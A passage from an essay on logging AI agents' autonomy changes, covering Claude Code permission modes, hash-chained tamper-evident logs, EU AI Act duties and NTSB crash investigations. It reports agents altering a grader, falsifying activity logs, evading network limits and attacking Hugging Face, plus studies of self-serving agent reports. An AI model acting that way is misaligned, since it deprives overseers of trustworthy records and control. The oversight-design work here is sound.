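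An administrator who wants smaller logs could also accidentally remove this information about levels by lowering the number of fields that OpenTelemetry may attach to an event. As the limit drops, decision events first lose the identifiers of the subagent and its parent, and soon after that the permission mode.

### Signs of whether anyone was watching

All these records describe the nominal level. Two of Claude Code's optional measurements give some evidence about the effective level. Its traces, which follow a request from one step to the next, include the time an action spent waiting for a permission decision. If a programmer approves a 40-line script after half a second, they haven't read it. A long wait doesn't show that they read it, because they may have been doing something else.

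Claude Code also measures active time, separating the user's keyboard activity from the time the agent spends working. A programmer who doesn't touch the keyboard for half an hour may be at lunch or may be watching the screen closely. These measurements can identify some cases of poor supervision but cannot confirm good supervision. They would also let an employer monitor how employees spend their time, which is a reason to collect them sparingly.

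### Logs that the agent could alter

A coding agent usually runs with the user's own access to the computer, so it may be able to edit a log stored there. An agent asked to free up disk space might delete old logs because they are large, without intending to deceive anyone.

Auto mode's classifier blocks attempts to write to Claude Code's session transcripts by default, whether the agent edits the file directly or uses a shell command. But the classifier misses some forbidden actions, and bypass mode does not use it, so it is safer to keep the log where the agent has no access. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about robots, and proposes moving permission checks, monitoring and human override out of the agent and into a separate layer. In 1,000 simulated trials, such a layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but a log that the agent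 cannot reach does not depend on a filter to stop the rest.

An organisation can get most of this protection by sending events to its own server as they happen. Administrators can lock the destination so that a developer's settings cannot redirect the events. They also have to lock the setting that turns the export on, or a developer or a project's settings file can switch it off. The server should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones. The agent must not have access to the server's password, because it could use it to send false entries.

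A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find a different text that gives the same one. The chain works as follows:

1. The logger writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It adds that hash to the second entry, then calculates the hash of the whole second entry.
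3. It repeats this for each new entry, so every hash depends on all the entries before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to a separate computer that the agent cannot change.
5. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares the results with the separate copies.

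If the agent changes the trigger in the sample log's second entry, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the third. The agent could hide this by recalculating every later hash, but the log would then differ from the copy on the other computer. Comparing the log with that copy also reveals whether someone has removed entries from the end, which can't be detected from the chain alone because a shortened chain is still consistent.

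More frequent copies leave less of the log open to undetected changes. If the logger sends a copy of the hash every minute, an agent can rewrite at most the last minute of the log without detection. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes, so the copies would total about 46 kilobytes a day.

A hash chain protects entries only after the logger has written them. If the harness never logs standing rules, or logs the wrong initiator, the chain will preserve an incomplete or false record. Anthropic's monitoring documentation describes no hash chain for Claude Code's events, but it does describe a SHA-256 hash of an organisation's managed settings. This hash helps identify the rule version, because two machines with the same hash have the same managed policy.

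Privacy law can require an organisation to delete someone's personal data, which would break such a chain if the data were part of an entry. The organisation can avoid this by storing the data and a random value outside the chain, and recording only a hash of the two combined. It can then delete both without affecting the rest of the log.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk. The requirement largely excludes cars because the EU regulates them through vehicle law.

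| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
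| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Claude Code deletes local session transcripts after 30 days by default. An organisation that used a similar agent for a high-risk purpose and kept no other logs would lose its records about five months too early.

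The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

None of the four articles explicitly requires a log of changes in autonomy level. Article 12 describes the events to log by their purpose. The log must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and allow the deployer to monitor the system in use.

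These purposes arguably cover many level changes. Suppose an agent that screens job applicants normally recommends rejections for a recruiter to approve, but for one week it rejects people by itself. A deployer that could not identify that week would have trouble monitoring the system or finding the applicants whose rejections nobody had reviewed.

A provider could argue that a log of each decision and its approver is enough, without a separate entry for the change of level, and the Act gives this view some support. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the log, including the people who verified each result. It has no such list for other high-risk systems, which leaves open what their logs must record about human involvement. Requiring a separate entry seems the better reading where a change of level affects risk,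 but until regulators or courts settle the question, providers have considerable freedom to decide what to log.

Technical standards could reduce that freedom. ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. In 2025 it became a draft international standard, which national standards bodies vote and comment on. The draft covers a common set of capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. With such a standard, every company's logs could use the same field names for level changes. However, following an international standard does not by itself establish compliance with the Act. A provider is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements that standard covers.

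## Why direction and cause belong in the record

Because the EU's AI Act leaves most companies free to decide how they log changes of level, a company could keep nothing but a monthly total. That would be cheap and would reveal little about its staff or customers. The argument for recording more has five premises:

1. Responsibility for what a system did depends partly on who had control at the time and on who or what had changed it.
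2. A count of transitions shows neither.
3. With the time and direction of each transition, a reader can work out who had control at any moment.
4. The cause of a transition shows whether it was routine or a warning.
5. People can correct a faulty trigger only if they know when it fired.

If all five hold, a useful record has to state the direction and cause of each transition as well as its time.

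The first premise has long had support. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for monitoring agents, argued that activity logs let investigators tie an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user. The premise needs the word "partly" because a driver who gets the wheel back two seconds before an impact has control of the car but could hardly have prevented the crash.

A record also cannot make anyone accountable for what it contains. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. A log provides answerability at most. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that technical controls on agents do not lead to accountability unless users, auditors and affected third parties can connect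 them to authority, evidence and remedy.

Four transitions in an hour could mean that a human approved almost every action or almost none. Even if all four narrowed the system's autonomy, the number is hard to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent interventions may come from vigilant supervisors or from poor control earlier in the process, so the reasons for them are more informative than the total.

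### When a reader can infer the direction

The third premise fails in one simple case. Suppose a coding agent has only two levels, Manual and auto, and the session starts in Manual. The first transition must be a widening, the second a narrowing, and so on, so a list of transition times is enough to work out the direction of each transition and the agent's level at any point.

A list of transition times without directions fits two opposite histories if the reader doesn't know the starting level. Suppose a session runs from 10:00 to 11:00, with transitions at 10:10, 10:15 and 10:55. The agent spent 10 minutes in auto if the session started in manual, and 50 if it started in auto. Recording the direction of any one transition would show which history is correct.

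A missing entry does similar damage, since it reverses every level the reader infers afterwards. Stating the direction each time exposes most such gaps, because two widenings in a row are impossible with two levels. (The loss of two neighbouring entries would still go unnoticed.)

When accept-edits mode sits between Manual and auto, each transition has two possible destinations. Even if the starting level is known, a reader can't infer the sequence of levels from a record showing only that transitions happened. A list of n transitions is consistent with 2ⁿ histories, which is 8 after three transitions and 1,024 after ten.

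Labelling each transition as a widening or a narrowing helps less than one might expect. Suppose a session starts in Manual and the log contains a widening followed by a narrowing. The agent may have gone to accept edits and back, to auto and back, or to auto and then to accept edits. The labels rule out only one of the four possible histories, and the reader still doesn't know whether the agent ended in Manual or accept edits.

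The third premise therefore needs a stronger reading, in which each entry names the levels before and after the change. Naming both levels also avoids having to decide which is more autonomous. That can be unclear when a switch to auto mode suspends a broad rule the user had saved. The weaker reading is enough for a car whose automation is either on or off.

### What the cause adds

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a case in which a log recorded transitions but not their causes. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 feature, hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the other driver. One of Ford's data programs had recorded several changes of driving mode on that trip, but it did not distinguish changes started by the driver from those started by the system.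 The entry would have been the same whether the driver took over to leave the motorway or the system disengaged because it could no longer detect the lane.

A total can hide a lot, as in this invented example. An organisation's coding agents have 1,000 narrowings in each of two months. "Failure" here means something broke, such as the connection to the classifier.

| Cause of the narrowing | First month | Second month |
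|---|---|---|
| A person stepped in | 600 | 300 |
| An automatic trigger fired | 300 | 600 |
| Failure | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who has only the totals would conclude that nothing had changed. The recorded causes show that human interventions have halved and automatic ones have doubled, but they don't show why, and at least six explanations fit.

| Explanation | Further data that would support it |
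|---|---|
| The triggers now catch trouble before people have to | Reviewers find most automatic narrowings justified, and fewer errors in finished work |
| People are watching less closely | They catch fewer planted errors than in the first month |
| The triggers fire too easily | Reviewers find many narrowings unnecessary, and users reverse them at once |
| The agents have different work | The shift disappears when reviewers compare similar tasks |
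| More sessions start with an automatic checker | The shift disappears among sessions that started in the same mode |
| The software labels events differently | The first month's figures change when reviewers apply the new labels to them |

The fifth explanation is realistic. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026, it put a classifier into sessions where people had answered the prompts. A change like that could raise the number of automatic narrowings even if the classifier had not improved and nobody had become less careful.

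A fairly small sample could distinguish the first explanation from the third. Suppose reviewers examine 100 automatic narrowings from each month and find that 80 of the first month's were justified, which suggests about 240 out of 300 for the whole month. If they find 80 justified in the second month too, the estimate for that month is 480 out of 600, and the extra 240 could have replaced most of the 300 missing human interventions. If they find only 40, the estimate is again 240, so all of the increase is false alarms and nothing has replaced the missing interventions. With samples of 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain a difference between 80 and 40.

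The steady number of failures also doesn't show whether the failure rate changed. If the agents worked 10,000 hours in the first month and 20,000 in the second, the rate fell by half, from one failure per 100 hours to one per 200. Calculating the rate requires a record of working time alongside the log of transitions.

### Correcting a trigger

The fifth premise is too strong. A developer can test a trigger on prepared cases and improve it without any record of its use, as Anthropic did when it strengthened auto mode's classifier against synthetic attacks. But test cases may differ from ordinary work. Auto mode's miss rates in Anthropic's sample and on AmPermBench differed so much that a developer who relied on either test alone could badly misjudge the trigger in a third setting.

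Records of when triggers fire in real use provide evidence from the setting where the system has to work. In the robot design by Qin and colleagues, the log includes the reason for each intervention, and the system uses these reasons to adjust its thresholds. An operator who finds that one trigger causes most of the false alarms can change only that trigger, whereas an operator with just a total count could only make all the triggers more or less sensitive.

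Firings can reveal false alarms but not misses. A trigger that never fires may be perfectly set, or it may be broken.

### Transitions that should have happened

In the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver did not take over, the system gave no alert, and the automatic emergency brake did not engage. Even a perfect log of transitions would have had no entry for those seconds. If the most dangerous events are reductions in autonomy that should happen but don't, a detailed log of the transitions that do happen could falsely reassure its readers.

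Part of the answer is to log more than completed transitions. The Ford's crash recorder logged separately whether emergency braking was switched on and whether the car had requested it. Emergency braking was switched on but the car had not requested it, so the NTSB could tell that the driver had not disabled it and that the car had failed to detect a hazard.

Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both drivers. A module in the Ford recorded that the car detected a vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before the impact, but with too little confidence to brake. The same module in the San Antonio car had recorded nothing about its crash, and investigators could not establish why.

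The NTSB (2026) has since asked the regulator NHTSA to require recorders in new Level 2 cars to log when the system was available, when it engaged or blocked activation, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. For a coding agent, a comparable entry could mark each action that the classifier's first stage flagged and its second stage allowed.

Some missing transitions would still leave no sign in the record, because neither the system nor the person noticed anything wrong. Finding them requires other evidence, such as a review of randomly chosen periods of work in which the level never changed.

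### Causes behind the cause

A log might give the cause of a narrowing as "user pressed Shift+Tab", when the user pressed the keys because the agent had made a stray edit. The agent may have made that edit because the request was vague, because a file contained misleading text or because a model update had changed its behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain with three kinds of cause, none of which appears in that log entry: the system's training and design, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it handled the task.

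Accident research gives reasons to worry about a field labelled "cause". *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes "root cause seduction", the tendency of healthcare investigators to look for a single cause, and finds that many analyses stop at human error. The remedies can be similarly weak. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, one study of such investigations found that hospitals most often responded with training and policy reminders, and rarely redesigned the process.

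A fixed list of reasons could make this worse. *A holistic view of maritime navigation accidents and risk indicators* criticises accident investigation checklists that focus on individuals, because investigators tend to find what they look for. It cites the view that investigators construct causes rather than simply find them. If a log lists eight possible reasons for a transition, most investigations may settle on one of them.

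This objection holds against any log that claims to explain events, but the entry only has to state the trigger, which is usually an observable fact. An investigator can add an explanation later in a separate field without altering the original. The trigger still distinguishes a switch triggered by a user's keypress from one triggered by three refusals in a row, and it gives the investigator a place to start in the chain of events. For tracing the chain further back, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of each component, details of the tools the agent used, and a change log for every new version.

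The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash partly to a driver distracted by the car's navigation screen and a monitoring system whose alert timer restarted at every brief glance at the road. No log entry could have contained this explanation at the time, but investigators reached it partly from logged data about where the driver was looking.

### Who writes the entry

A system's explanation of its own actions may be wrong in the system's favour. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested language models that explain the decisions of an agent controlling electricity generation. When the agent took an objectively wrong action, the models justified it 80–95% of the time, in 20 trials for each of three models. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports on their own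 work mentioned only about one action in eleven, and that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report shifted back towards that plan.

These findings are a good reason to keep the agent's own account out of the cause field. The harness can log a keypress or a third refusal without asking the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the system watching an agent should always write the record. They cite an incident at OpenAI in mid-2026 in which agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites the same incident, which included an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in arguing that evidence should not depend only on records in an environment that the agents can influence.

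The company can still access a log that is kept away from the agent, and the company's conduct may also be in question. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity in that incident. Tamper-evident storage would expose a later deletion only if someone outside the company held a copy of the hashes, and it could not restore the missing entries.

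A log can accurately record a classification that is itself wrong. The San Antonio car's monitoring system rated its driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and the driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention". But the system's gaze data showed that he had looked at the road for only one of those five seconds. If the recorder had kept only the rating, the record would have supported the driver's mistaken account. Where a trigger depends on a classification, the record should therefore include the measurements behind it.

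Investigators can also compare the log with other sources. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe a rehearsal with such a recorder. Some volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot. Others investigated it by interviewing the injured person and witnesses and comparing their testimony with the robot's data.

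### People who know that someone is counting

Anyone judged by a log has a reason to avoid entries that look bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A test driver in California could also improve a company's disengagement rate by taking over less often. If managers treat a worker as slow or timid every time the worker narrows an agent's autonomy, people will let the agent run when they ought to stop it.

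Recording the cause helps a little, since a manager can see that a system's autonomy was narrowed as a precaution and leave that change out of any score. But once precautions don't count, people have a reason to call every narrowing a precaution. A trigger that the software records automatically is harder to relabel than a reason someone picks from a menu.

How the organisation uses the entries matters more. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge whether a decision was reasonable given the information available, whatever its outcome, and that the public summary leave out the names of people who raised objections. They compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished. Such a written promise protects people only if managers keep it, and the log makes it easier to break.

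The same entries can reveal private details about people who have done nothing that needs review. The time and initiator of each transition may be enough to reconstruct much of a programmer's working day. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "traceability paradox": investigators must be able to audit a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error, but its audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. The paper argues that engineering alone cannot resolve this conflict, because someone has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much accountability.

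Transition entries need to store comparatively little, because they can leave out what the user and the agent wrote. They may also reduce the need to keep that text. When Anthropic wanted to know why people interrupted Claude Code, it had Claude infer the reasons afterwards from each interruption and the surrounding session. Recording a short reason at the time of each interruption would have made some of that reading unnecessary.

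An organisation can also replace names with codes and limit how long it keeps the full logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a developer extends if an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier work such as financial decisions. Letting people opt out protects them too, but it leaves gaps in the evidence. Ford's customers can stop sharing data and still use BlueCruise, and if those who opt out drive differently from the rest, the remaining data will not represent all users.

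### What outside reviewers could do with the records

Auditors, regulators and researchers rarely have time to read everything, but if the log records causes, they can sample each cause separately. A random sample of 100 narrowings from either month of the invented example would contain only about ten failures, too few to say much about them. Taking about 33 from each cause would include more of the rare cases, and the reviewer could still estimate figures for all narrowings by weighting each group by its size. A further sample of sessions without any transition would help to find narrowings that should have happened.

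Reviewers could also compare versions of a system. Suppose that automatic triggers fire three times per 100 hours under an old version and four times under a new one. After 1,000 hours with each, the counts would be about 30 and 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 10,000 hours, they would be about 300 and 400, and chance would be an unlikely explanation if the events are independent. A fair comparison also needs the same logging rules and similar tasks, because the new version might have had harder work.

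If an agent gained a level by passing an evaluation, reviewers would also need the record of that evaluation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that such records include what the grader saw, the marking scheme and the grader's decision.

Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. Tesla submitted about 85% of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2025, and most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars had transmitted. Ford's transmitted data did not include airbag deployment, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later. The NTSB thinks manufacturers probably underreport these crashes, so a company can look more dangerous because it keeps better records.

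Reconstructing a single incident takes the most access. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the police and the NTSB needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to establish that the system was on. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators of incidents involving AI agents may need the exact model version, its settings and sometimes access to the model itself. According to Fortune, the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the internal model largely responsible. They also had a lot to read. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

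Agents in the OpenAI incident got around their network restrictions without anyone granting them more autonomy, so a log of authorised level changes would have contained no increases. Reviewers could still have compared each agent's permitted level in that log with an independent record of its network traffic to find actions the level did not allow. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.
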